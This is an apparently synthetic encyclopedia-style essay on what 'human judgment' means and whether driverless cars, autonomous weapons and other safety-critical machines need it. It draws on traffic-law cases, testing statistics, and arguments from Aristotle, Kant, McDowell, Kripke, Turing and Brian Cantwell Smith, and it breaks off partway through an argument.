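# Human judgment and safety-critical machines: what the term means and whether machines need it

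## The question and the different meanings of "judgment"

Judgment, in its broadest sense, is deciding what a particular case calls for when general rules do not settle it. Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers often say that a machine needs human judgment before it may do work in which a mistake can kill, such as driving, flying, treating patients or aiming weapons. Some mean that the machine must think as a person does, some that it must do the job as well as a good person would, and some that a person must make the decision whatever the machine can do. "Judgment" can also refer to several different abilities, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it has judgment.

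### A stopped lorry and a solid line

A driverless car comes up behind a lorry that is blocking the lane while a crew unloads furniture. The road has a pavement along its edge and a solid line down the middle, which drivers may not normally cross. Morignot and Nashashibi (2012) described this case in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*. A human driver might wait a while, check that the oncoming lane is empty, and cross the line to pass the lorry. Morignot and Nashashibi thought that nobody would blame that driver, and that a police officer on the spot might even order the manoeuvre. The small driverless vehicle they had in mind, a CyCab, would keep to the rule and wait until the lorry moved.

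Developers have changed their minds about this case. Google's engineers at first programmed their cars never to cross a double yellow line, the American counterpart, according to Fortune (2015). Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now has its cars cross the line to go around a stopped delivery truck, according to *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Waymo's reasoning is that a driver should not cross the line but should not obstruct traffic either, and that a human stuck behind the truck would go around it.

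The car's behaviour depends on how the engineers represent the lane line. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and can brake, go left or go right. When they made the lane boundaries hard constraints, which the software may never violate, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind. When they instead attached a penalty to crossing each boundary, which the software weighs against other goals such as keeping traffic moving, the car could pass. A hard constraint against collisions still kept it out of the way of oncoming vehicles.

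### Five things people call judgment

Someone who says that the lorry calls for judgment may mean that it calls for the ability to see when a rule does not fit the case. This is the ability closest to what Kant called judgment and Aristotle called practical wisdom. Writing the exception into the rule only partly removes the need for it. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code, as set out in *Lines and lane markings on the road*, already lets a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle "if necessary, provided the road is clear". But a lorry waiting at a red light is stationary too, and a driver who swung out to pass it would have misread the rule. Engineers who code the exception themselves have the same problem. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a scheme by Manas and Paschke in which a car may cross a solid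 line to get past a stalled vehicle "if done with caution", but the car still needs a way to work out what caution requires. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission have consulted the public on similar cases, asking whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians.

Predicting is a separate skill. It means answering questions such as whether the lorry will move off in the next ten seconds or whether a motorcycle is about to come round the bend. These questions have right answers, which become known later, and a forecaster can get them right without any view on what the driver ought to do.

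Forecasts are rarely certain, so the driver also has to weigh risks. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vision system that puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, where it rates a road sign as more likely. A person could not tell the two frames apart. The car has to act in both. Where poor visibility could hide oncoming traffic, Gerdes and Thornton would keep a heavy penalty on crossing the line, however long the car has been stuck, and let the car use the hard shoulder if that is safe.

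Even with the odds settled, somebody has to decide how much each outcome matters. Morignot and Nashashibi gave their software a "driver emotion" setting. On "Relaxed" the car waited, and on "Nervous" it could cross the line. They left it to psychologists to say how many minutes should separate the two settings, because that depends on how a driver weighs obeying the law against getting somewhere. People disagree about how to weigh them. An interview from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, contains the argument that an automated vehicle should break a traffic law only when it must do so to avoid a collision. On that view, delay alone does not justify crossing, so the car should wait. If the obstacle is a slow cyclist, the cyclist's interests matter too. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) asked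 experts what the car should consider before crossing a double yellow line in that situation.

The remaining sense of "judgment" is being answerable for the decision, which has little to do with skill. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, pulled over a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. Bindley reports that an operator apologised through a speaker. The officers could not write a ticket because California law did not then let police cite a car without a driver, though the law was due to change. Burton and colleagues use the term "responsibility gap" for the wider problem that people may have helped to cause a harm without having had the kind of control that would make it fair to blame them. *What's my role?* (2024) cites Munch's point that the gap can also benefit individuals by sparing them unfair blame and relieving them of the burden of deciding.

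A human driver behind the lorry does all five things within a minute or so, which is probably why one word covers them. With a driverless car, they are divided among the software, which predicts, the engineers, who chose the penalties months earlier, and a company, which answers the phone.

### Why safety-critical tasks sharpen the question

A task is safety-critical if failure can kill or injure people or do comparable harm, whatever technology is involved. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), includes pacemakers and flight controls, but also systems that have no direct contact with people, such as ambulance dispatch. On October 26, 1992, London's ambulance service switched the whole city at once from manual to computer-aided dispatch. The new system worked at first but more or less stopped working as demand rose during the day. Knight sees good reason to think that the resulting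 delays led to deaths or injuries. *Safety Critical*, a definition from the engineers' professional body IEEE, adds that severe consequences justify special demands on how a system is developed and on the evidence developers must produce before putting it into use.

Such errors, like pulling out in front of a motorcycle, are hard or impossible to undo, so learning by trial and error, which works well enough for other software, would injure people here. The harm also comes from rare cases. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so nearly all driving provides almost no evidence of whether a driver will avoid a fatal mistake.

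Testing runs into the same rarity. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to travel to prove itself. If the true death rate per mile is F, the chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers must drive until that chance, worked out at the human rate, falls to 5%:

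n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 275 million miles, with no deaths at all.

A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Google's fleet had covered 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and Bindley puts Waymo's total at 100 million by December 2025. That is more than enough for studying injuries but still short of Kalra and Paddock's bound for deaths. Waymo also updates its software regularly, so those miles were driven by a series of slightly different versions.

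Besides accumulating enough mileage, a tester needs to know what counts as passing. The software meant to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England in an emergency passed 48% of its test cases. According to Knight, the real problem was that for many of the other tests nobody could determine whether the software had passed, although reports said it had failed them. In the lorry example, too, a tester cannot mark a car wrong for waiting four minutes without first deciding how long it should wait.

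Because tests leave gaps, developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for the driverless car would have to explain how far away its sensors can detect oncoming traffic and why that distance is enough for passing a lorry. *Safe AI* (2022) points to a weakness in safety cases. Designers now hand over to machines decisions that would otherwise need "non-specifiable properties such as human intuition or ethical judgement", and if they cannot specify what the machine should do, they will struggle to show that it does it. *Understanding* (2026) raises a different worry, that teams may end up polishing documents, while the people who approve a system need to understand its risks well enough to accept responsibility for them.

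A safety case holds only within a system's operational design domain, the places, weather and other conditions in which its designers mean it to work. Even within that domain, the cases a system meets in use can differ from those it learned from, which is called distribution shift. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of the 2nd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, expect this shift because autonomous systems work in open environments whose conditions change, sometimes slowly and sometimes fast. The machine can also cause the change itself. Morignot and Nashashibi recount that during a 2011 trial in La Rochelle, children made a game of stepping in front of a driverless bus that kept avoiding them.

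### Three claims about machines

The process claim is that a machine must judge in the way people do. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2009) comes close to this claim when it says that following procedures in the real world takes "significant leaps of interpretation and judgement", which the computers of the day could not make. The point about computers describes 2009 and needs fresh evidence now. The performance claim is that a machine only has to get results at least as good as a competent person's. Legal standards built around a competent and careful driver are one version of it. The human-decider claim is that certain decisions must stay with a person, however well a machine performs. The same paper observes that most armed forces and civil aviation already assume that one human is in charge in any situation and responsible for whatever happens.

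Each of these claims could be true while the other two are false. Suppose a car follows a fixed rule for passing stopped lorries, which is to wait ninety seconds, check that the other lane is clear, and go. Its record is better than that of human drivers. One day a lorry driver stops to shield an injured cyclist lying in the road ahead, and the car, following its rule, drives round the lorry towards the cyclist. A person would have wondered why the lorry had stopped. If only a system that reasons in that way can cope with cases nobody foresaw, the process claim is true and a good record is not enough. A machine that reasoned in that way could drive alone, so the decision would not have to stay with a person.

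A defender of the performance claim can fairly reply that how a car handles the injured cyclist is part of its performance, so a car that gets this wrong has not matched a competent driver. That narrows the dispute to whether anyone can show that a machine will perform well in unforeseen cases without knowing how it makes its decisions.

Suppose a learned system works nothing like a driver's mind but holds back for the cyclist and passes safely wherever a competent driver would. If other road users are entitled to safe and sensible driving and nothing more, only the performance claim is true.

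The human-decider claim is true only if a person must authorise crossing the line, perhaps because only a person can account for it and take the penalty. In that case the car must stop and call a remote operator, even if its software reasons exactly as the operator does, and even if the operator, who sees the road through a camera, makes slightly more mistakes. Alexander and colleagues thought a single responsible operator was legally and politically convenient, but warned that the arrangement tends to concentrate blame in one place and produce a poor approach to safety. The claim can also cover different decisions. *Understanding* is about people who decide whether to deploy a system at all, and someone could insist that a person make that decision while letting the car handle every lorry itself.

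### Changing the task

All three claims assume the task is fixed, but engineers often change it. A driverless metro runs on a sealed track, in many systems behind platform doors, so it never encounters a furniture van or an oncoming motorcycle. The train has to keep its distance, stop in the right place and close its doors safely, and fixed rules cover nearly all of that. Designers still exercise judgment when they decide what to fence out, and control-room staff do so when they step in because something has got onto the track.

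Road engineers do a milder version of this. Burton and colleagues describe motorway systems that are not allowed to overtake, and city vehicles that stay inside areas with detailed maps. These limits make the machine less capable, and a car that can't overtake is still stuck behind the lorry. A city that moved deliveries into loading bays would remove the problem for human drivers too. Limiting a machine's freedom can also make it safer to be near, because people who share a road with it need to anticipate what it will do. Alexander and colleagues thought it quite possible for an autonomous system to be "too clever and flexible to be safe".

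### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical and formal arguments can show what a claim implies, or that no finite list of rules will cover a task, but not how often a real machine fails. Legal texts establish what lawmakers require and whom they hold responsible, but not whether those choices were good. Experiments that give people and machines the same cases test the performance claim directly, though mostly on cases with known answers. Attempts to write judgment down, or to learn it from examples, reveal how much of it a given task needs, but success within the operating limits is little evidence of success outside them. Records of deployed systems are the best evidence of performance but weak evidence of process, since many ways of reaching decisions could produce a good record. Accident reports can trace how a missing judgment led to harm, but they give no rates and seldom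 capture cases where a machine avoided a mistake that a person would have made. Studies of trust measure what people will accept, which may differ from what is safe. The human-decider claim is the hardest to test with any of these methods, because someone who holds it has already granted that the machine may perform better.

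## Philosophical accounts of judgment

A person can know every relevant rule and still act badly. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, attributed this to a lack of experience or of good character. Kant, in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), attributed it to the fact that no rule comes with complete instructions for its own use. Kant's explanation seems to pose a bigger problem for machines, because computers work by following instructions.

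### Practical wisdom

Aristotle defined practical wisdom (*phronesis*) as a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. It differs from science, which proves things that could not be otherwise, and from craft, which aims at a product. Deliberate mistakes show the difference from craft. A sculptor who spoils a statue on purpose is a better sculptor than one who spoils it by accident, but someone who does wrong on purpose is no wiser than someone who does wrong by accident.

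Aristotle held that practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars as well as general knowledge. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. People learn particulars through experience, so he thought that the young could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom. He compared applying general knowledge to a particular case to seeing that a figure is a triangle. Proof cannot replace this kind of seeing, and he therefore advised listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say.

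Aristotle distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to reach whatever goal one has. A wicked person can be very clever. Practical wisdom also requires a good goal, which he thought only a good person can see, and sound reasoning. Someone who arrives at the right action through a false premise has not deliberated well. If the driverless car stays behind the lorry because its software has misclassified the injured cyclist as a traffic cone, it has not met Aristotle's standard, even though the cyclist is safe.

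Safety-critical work probably does not need all of this. Aristotle raised the objection that people could simply obey someone with practical wisdom, as patients get well by obeying doctors without studying medicine. Part of his reply was that a good person must choose right actions for their own sake. That gives people a reason to want wisdom themselves, but it does not show that passengers are less safe with a driver who merely does what a wise driver would do. He also counted medicine as a craft, and would probably have said the same of driving. The part of practical wisdom that carries over to crafts is the trained ability to perceive the particulars of a situation.

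### Why nobody can write it down

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) drew on Aristotle to argue that a good person's view of how to live is uncodifiable, meaning that it can't be fully stated in any finite set of rules that people or machines could follow. He argued against the view that a good person holds general principles, notices a fact and deduces what to do. On that view, someone who misses a party to comfort a friend has applied a principle about friends in trouble to the fact that this friend is in trouble.

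Several concerns can bear on one situation, as when an action would upset one person but protect another's rights. A good person sees one of these facts as the one that matters in that situation, and McDowell denied that anybody could rank such concerns in advance for every situation. However carefully people drew up a code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike them as wrong.

He thought that people resist this conclusion because they assume that acting consistently means following a principle one could state. To loosen the assumption he borrowed an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil told to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008. Everything up to 1000 fits "add 2", but it fits the following rule just as well, where n is the position in the series:

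f(n) = 2n when n is at most 500, and f(n) = 4n − 1000 when n is greater than 500.

Nothing the pupil wrote before that point shows which rule the pupil was following. McDowell concluded that even in arithmetic, people's confidence about the next step does not come from detecting a formula in one another's heads. A kind person who cannot state a formula for kindness may therefore be acting as consistently as someone doing addition.

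The number series answers an objection to uncodifiability, but it is not evidence for uncodifiability, because anyone can state the rule "add 2". The evidence is the common experience that codes of conduct run into exceptions, which McDowell expected any unprejudiced reader to recognise. This is persuasive about a whole view of how to live, but weaker for a bounded task, where engineers can remove many of the exceptions by narrowing the operating limits, as they do for a driverless metro.

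Someone could also keep the rules but stop treating them as absolute. Each rule would then state a reason for or against an action, and other reasons could outweigh it. The penalties that Gerdes and Thornton attached to crossing lane lines work this way. McDowell could reply that a fixed set of weights is another code and will have its own exceptions. He also thought that weighing misdescribes some virtues. When courage requires staying, a courageous person does not count the danger as a reason to run at all, not even as one that duty outweighs. An engineer could imitate this by setting the weight on danger to zero in certain situations, but would then need a rule for identifying them.

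### Kant's regress

Kant's argument covers every rule, including rules with no exceptions. In *The Analytic of Principles* he described understanding as the faculty of rules and judgment as the ability to tell whether a case falls under a rule. With the solid white line as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. A driver knows the rule that one may cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear.
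2. To use the rule, the driver must tell whether this road is clear now.
3. Suppose a second rule defines a clear road as one with no oncoming vehicle within 200 metres. The driver must now tell whether the dark shape by the hedge is an oncoming vehicle.
4. A third rule, defining "oncoming vehicle", would need applying too, and so would every rule after it.
5. Anyone who manages to apply a rule must therefore, at some point, apply one without a further rule for doing so.

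Kant concluded that judgment is a "peculiar talent" that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician, judge or ruler may know the rules well enough to teach them but still misapply them, either from a lack of talent or from too little training on examples and real cases. Kant valued examples because they sharpen judgment, but he thought that they seldom match a rule exactly and that they get people used to treating rules as formulas instead of grasping the principle. He saw no remedy for a complete lack of the talent, which he called stupidity in a footnote.

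Kant made an exception for the most basic concepts, such as cause, because he thought philosophers could specify, in advance of experience, what they apply to. This exception doesn't cover the concepts a driver applies when looking at a hedge. In *Kant's Theory of Taste*, Allison (2001) concludes that for Kant the regress has to stop with somebody simply seeing that the case fits the rule, which is very close to Aristotle's remark about the triangle.

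Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) separates two kinds of judgment. Determinant judgment starts with a rule and places a case under it, as when a doctor recognises measles. Reflective judgment starts with a case and has to find a rule for it, as when a doctor meets a group of patients whose symptoms match no known disease and works out what they have in common.

Kant argued that people searching for new rules must assume that nature's variety falls under laws orderly enough for them to find, and that this assumption cannot come from experience. He found this assumption in old maxims such as "Nature takes the shortest way." Allison argues that ordinary judgments about the world involve both applying concepts and forming them, since people could not apply concepts unless they had also formed concepts by comparing things. If that is right, a machine that only sorts cases into categories its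 designers have given it does only part of what Kant meant by judging, because the designers formed the categories.

### Wittgenstein's different problem

Kant assumed that a rule has a definite meaning and asked how anyone applies it to a case. Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what gives a rule a definite meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes his paradox that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

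The philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into a challenge from an imaginary sceptic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. Suppose a person has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant another operation, "quaddition":

x quus y = x + y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

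All the person's past sums fit both addition and quaddition. If the person meant quaddition, the right answer now is 5. The sceptic allows the person a perfect memory and access to every fact about their mind and behaviour, and asks which of those facts makes 125 correct.

The obvious answers face objections. The person may recall an instruction, such as to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. The person may be disposed to answer 125, but nobody has a disposition to add numbers too long to read, and a disposition is a fact about what someone will say, not about what they ought to say. Kripke also rejected the idea that the person works like an adding machine, because a real machine is finite and can break down, and its movements alone do not determine which of them are faults.

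A talent for applying rules would stop Kant's regress, but it would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who wants to know what makes an application correct and therefore what the talent is a talent for. Margolis (2013), in *The Regress Argument in Kant, Wittgenstein, and the Pittsburgh "Pragmatists"*, points out that the regress did not bother Kant, whereas Wittgenstein set out to dismantle the thinking behind it. Wittgenstein held that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in what people call following the rule and breaking it. According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, some of Kripke's critics accused him of ignoring that part of § 201. McDowell sided with Wittgenstein against the sceptic. He thought that people apply rules in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what, and that it is a mistake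 to look for a deeper guarantee.

The sceptic's question arises for both people and machines, so it does not favour people, but it does matter for testing. A car that has correctly passed a thousand stopped lorries may have learned to pass them when the road is clear, or to pass them when the road is clear unless the lorry is a make it has not yet met. Both rules fit the thousand successes. Those successes also do not determine which rule the car should follow, so people have to supply that standard.

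### Turing and the broken traffic light

The mathematician Turing (1950) addressed what he called the argument from informality of behaviour, which draws a conclusion about machines directly from the lack of rules. He accepted its premise that it appears impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality. For example, a driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but that decision may well lead to some other difficulty later.

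The argument then continues that if each person had a definite set of rules of conduct, people would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so people are not machines. This is invalid. The same reasoning would show that a bicycle has no wheels, because all lorries have wheels and a bicycle is not a lorry.

Turing suspected that people miss the mistake because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can be aware of and act on, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Anything governed by complete laws of behaviour is a machine of some sort, and any such machine is governed by such laws. The argument therefore becomes valid if it is restated in terms of laws of behaviour, but it then needs the premise that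 people have no complete laws of this kind. Turing replied that scientists look for such laws by observation, and that no amount of observation would entitle them to say there are none.

Turing wrote a small programme for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried. This supported his argument that an observer could watch a machine for years without finding the laws that completely govern its behaviour. Failing to find the rules behind a surgeon's decisions is likewise poor evidence that they have no mechanism.

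Turing's reply shows that people's lack of a complete set of rules of conduct does not by itself make them different from machines, but it does not show that a machine could judge well. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view that machines would one day imitate human conversation well.

### Whether the regress rules out machine judgment

Kant's regress applies equally to people and machines, since none of its steps depends on what the driver is made of. It shows that no agent can consult a further rule each time it applies one, so at some point the agent must rely on something other than a rule. People do apply rules, so the regress does not show that machines cannot.

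A computer's wiring makes an instruction take effect, so the processor does not look up a rule for obeying it. Turing imagined a learning machine that would obey commands in the same way. From "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true", the machine would derive a command to do its homework. Its construction would then make the homework start automatically, without a further rule for obeying the command.

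A follower of Kant can reply that this skips the hard part, because the circuits act on a symbol for "oncoming vehicle", while the driver's problem was how to get from a dark shape to that symbol. This objection works well against a machine whose designers write out every category by hand, since their definitions have to stop somewhere and the machine will eventually meet a shape they do not settle. It is much weaker against a system that has learned to sort images from examples, because such a system responds to the image directly, as a person does, without applying a definition of a vehicle. How well it responds has to be tested, and the regress argument does not help to measure this, just as it does not help to distinguish good doctors from bad ones.

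Another reply is that circuits merely react, whereas a judge cares about getting the answer right. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith has defended a similar view. It may be correct, but it adds a premise about caring that is not part of the regress argument.

Turing argued that a machine with fixed operating rules could still improve its judgment, because learning changes other, more temporary rules while the operating rules stay the same. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In a modern neural network, the arithmetic stays fixed while training changes the numbers it works on. So the regress gives the process claim some support against a machine that relies entirely on rules its designers wrote, but it doesn't show that whatever takes over from those rules must resemble a human mind.

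### Uncodifiable, uncomputable and unlearnable

"Judgment cannot be reduced to rules" can mean that nobody can state a finite set of rules that settles every case in advance. McDowell argues for this, and Turing concedes it. Kant's regress supports a slightly different point, that applying even a complete set of rules would require judgment.

The same words can mean that judgment is not computable, so that no algorithm could produce the right answers. None of the arguments above reaches that conclusion. McDowell allowed that a physiological mechanism might explain why people's behaviour stays on course. If a computer could simulate that mechanism, the behaviour would be computable even though no principle summed it up. His argument leaves open whether a computer could do so.

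For a bounded task whose cases have right answers, the claim is mathematically false. A camera with a million pixels, each with 256 possible levels, can produce 256^1,000,000 different images. That number has about 2.4 million digits but is finite, as is the number of possible one-minute films. A table giving the best response to each film would count as an algorithm. If two situations produced the same film but called for different responses, a driver relying on that camera couldn't tell them apart either.

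Nobody could build such a table, and filling it in would require the judgment it was meant to replace. The table is a finite rulebook only in a sense compatible with McDowell's claim, which is about principles that people could formulate before they meet the cases. For engineers, the question is whether a programme small enough to build can match the table closely enough, and philosophical argument cannot settle that.

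Finally, someone may mean that judgment cannot be learned from examples, so that no finite set of cases could prepare a learner for new ones. Something computable may still be unlearnable in this sense. Turing's Manchester programme was short and computable, but he thought nobody could learn to predict it from its replies. Aristotle, Kant and McDowell suggest that judgment can be learned from examples. Aristotle traced it to experience, and Kant thought that practice and examples improve it. McDowell observed that pupils see what to do in a few instances, hear some explanation of why, and then handle new instances on their own.

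Aristotle, Kant and McDowell were all describing human learners, and they all attached conditions. Aristotle required good character, Kant a natural talent, and McDowell a common human nature and shared forms of life. Kripke's example shows why some condition is necessary. Any finite set of examples fits many rules, so a learner must already be inclined to continue in some ways rather than others. Kant's assumption that nature is orderly is one such inclination. The question about machines that these arguments leave most open is whether a machine can get suitable inclinations from its design and from large amounts of human data, without living a human life, and learned systems are the place to look for an answer.

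Some recent writers move too quickly from the claim that judgment cannot be codified to the claim that machines cannot have it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that the human capacity to appreciate situations is uncodifiable and makes possible insights that AI systems cannot have. This conclusion needs a premise about learning, and the one the paper offers is that nobody could train a targeting system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. But McDowell's pupils also learn without having met every factor, so this premise does not show that a machine could not.

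## Arguments that machines lack the judgment they need

Kant's regress applies to people as well as machines, so anyone arguing that only people can judge has to identify something else that people have and machines lack. Recent writers have proposed caring about the truth, acting for moral reasons, a sensitivity that nobody can write down, expertise in uncertain situations, and the authority to decide what a machine is for.

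### Reckoning without caring

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been arguing since the 1960s that skilled people rely on know-how they cannot state as rules. Both were thinking mainly of programs whose rules people had written by hand. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who had also worked as a computer scientist, aimed at systems that learn as well. His argument in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) went roughly like this:

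1. Judging requires commitment to the world, which means telling how things are from how they seem and caring about getting it right.
2. Existing AI systems, including those that learn, have no such commitment.
3. They therefore do not judge, however well they calculate.
4. Some situations demand judgment.
5. People should therefore not rely on these systems in those situations.

Smith called what the systems do "reckoning". In his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he predicted that reckoning systems would change the world. He described judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought that suits its situation and is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes a passage in which Smith likened judgment to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

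Brian Cantwell Smith argued that AI systems lack judgment because nothing matters to them. "They don't give a damn," he wrote, in a line that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. He thought that early AI had failed because its designers assumed that the world comes divided into neat objects, and that neural networks do better because they find patterns in raw detail such as pixels. A system that learns to recognise lorries from photographs is therefore not a counterexample to his argument, which did not rest on rules.

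In one of Smith's examples, which Keer reproduces, a user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before the copying starts, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith argued that the computer cannot tell a particular stick from the description "whatever is in the drive", so for the computer nothing has gone wrong.

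A passenger could ask how a machine's caring affects their safety. If caring changes what a system does, a system without it will do worse in some situations, and testers can look for those situations. If caring doesn't change what the system does, the passenger is just as safe without it. An airbag, for example, doesn't care about anything, and caring wouldn't make it safer.

Mitchell argues that however much data an AI system has learned from, there will always be situations the data doesn't cover. She illustrates this with a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. He opens a last door, labelled "Everything Else", and finds himself outside. People can cope with unfamiliar situations, she argues, because they live in the world and have a stake in it. If she is right, caring does affect performance, but mostly in cases that no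 tester has thought of.

This is probably the best version of Smith's argument for anyone interested in safety, but it turns a philosophical point into a prediction about where machines will fail. Failures in strange situations can also have more ordinary causes, such as a missing sensor or too few examples. An engineer could prevent the trick by having the computer check the stick's serial number. If the trickster had forged the serial number too, the swap would also fool most people.

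Smith also called judgment something to which human thinking should aspire, which allows that much human thinking falls short. A driver on the familiar road home, thinking about dinner, may only be reckoning. Smith's distinction does not settle whether that driver would make fewer fatal mistakes than a machine that replaced them. He advised using reckoning systems only when people are ready to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data involved, which nobody could literally do for a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers.

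### Killing for the right reasons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons, objects that they "would lack human judgment and the ability to understand context". Better technology might answer that. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections that it could never answer, and proposed two. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, set out the one from uncodifiability as follows:

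1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment.
2. People cannot codify it.
3. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot exercise moral judgment.

Purves and colleagues mainly argued that nobody can codify moral judgment. They drew on McDowell and on Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who denies that moral judgment depends on general principles at all. They took no position on what it depends on instead. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together, and they thought a programmed machine could have none of these.

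Purves and colleagues spent much less time on why a machine would need a moral code, and Danaher disputes that part of their argument. A programmer who uses machine learning gives the machine a method for finding patterns in a large set of sample cases, and the machine arrives at its own moral principles without the programmer writing any down. Engineers might also one day copy the workings of a human brain without knowing what principles, if any, it follows. Purves and colleagues held that their argument, if correct, would apply to every future machine and in every possible world that contains minds and morality, but it relies on a picture of programming that was already incomplete in 2015.

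Their other argument concerns reasons, and machine learning does not obviously help with it:

1. Anyone who decides whom to kill in war must act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes an attitude, such as believing that some fact counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. There is therefore something wrong with letting a machine decide whom to kill, even if it picks a legitimate target.

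Purves and colleagues supported this with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people he hates, although he kills only enemy combatants. The other is a sociopath who follows the rules but does not care whether other people die. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such men as a matter of policy, and Purves and colleagues thought people should feel the same about an army of autonomous weapons. Some of that unease, though, is probably worry that the men's hatred or indifference might someday lead them to break the rules, and that worry is hard to set aside even though the example stipulates perfect conduct.

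Danaher gives a case that favors the machine. A human soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and often misreads the scene, and so picks a wrong target 20% of the time. A machine doesn't act for moral reasons but picks a wrong target only 5% of the time. Over a thousand decisions, the soldier makes 200 such mistakes and the machine 50. Anyone who still prefers the soldier has to explain why acting for the right reasons justifies 150 more attacks on the wrong people.

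Purves and colleagues granted that machines might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, and that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection. They also accepted the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine, because only the discriminating mine chooses whom to kill. They would weigh that objection against the lives the discriminating mine would spare.

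*In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* defends the roboticist Ronald Arkin's lower standard, that a robot need not be morally perfect, only better than the average human soldier. Arkin relied mainly on a 2006 study by the US Army's medical command, in which troops in Iraq admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and said they were unsure what counted as a war crime.

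It is also unclear whose reasons matter. A cruise missile has no reasons, and people judge the attack by the reasons of whoever launched it. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon only where everyone it could attack is a legitimate target might supply the right reasons in the same way. Purves and colleagues could answer that the officer chose the place but left the choice of victim to the weapon. Two of them, Purves and Jenkins, seem to have found the matter harder later. Their paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledges that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing.

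The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that since military robots will sometimes err, engineers should make them able to interpret blame and respond to it. This would narrow the gap between robots and soldiers. A robot that changed its conduct when people blamed it would be responding to reasons in at least a thin sense, though a critic could say it was only adjusting its behavior.

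The demand that an agent act for the right reasons is much less persuasive outside war. Most patients would choose the better of two surgeons even if she operates for the money. Purves and colleagues hoped that their objection would not apply to driverless cars, which they thought had the advantage of making fewer factual and practical mistakes.

### If people could code it, they would have

Wood and Rebera support their claim that human judgment is uncodifiable with a point about machines. While discussing whether one machine could supervise another, they remark in a parenthesis that if the human capacities involved were codifiable, somebody could code them into the machines and probably would. Spelled out, the argument is:

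1. If people could codify the human capacity to appreciate situations, they could build it into machines and probably would have done so.
2. Machines do not have it.
3. People therefore cannot codify it.
4. Machines can have only what people can codify.
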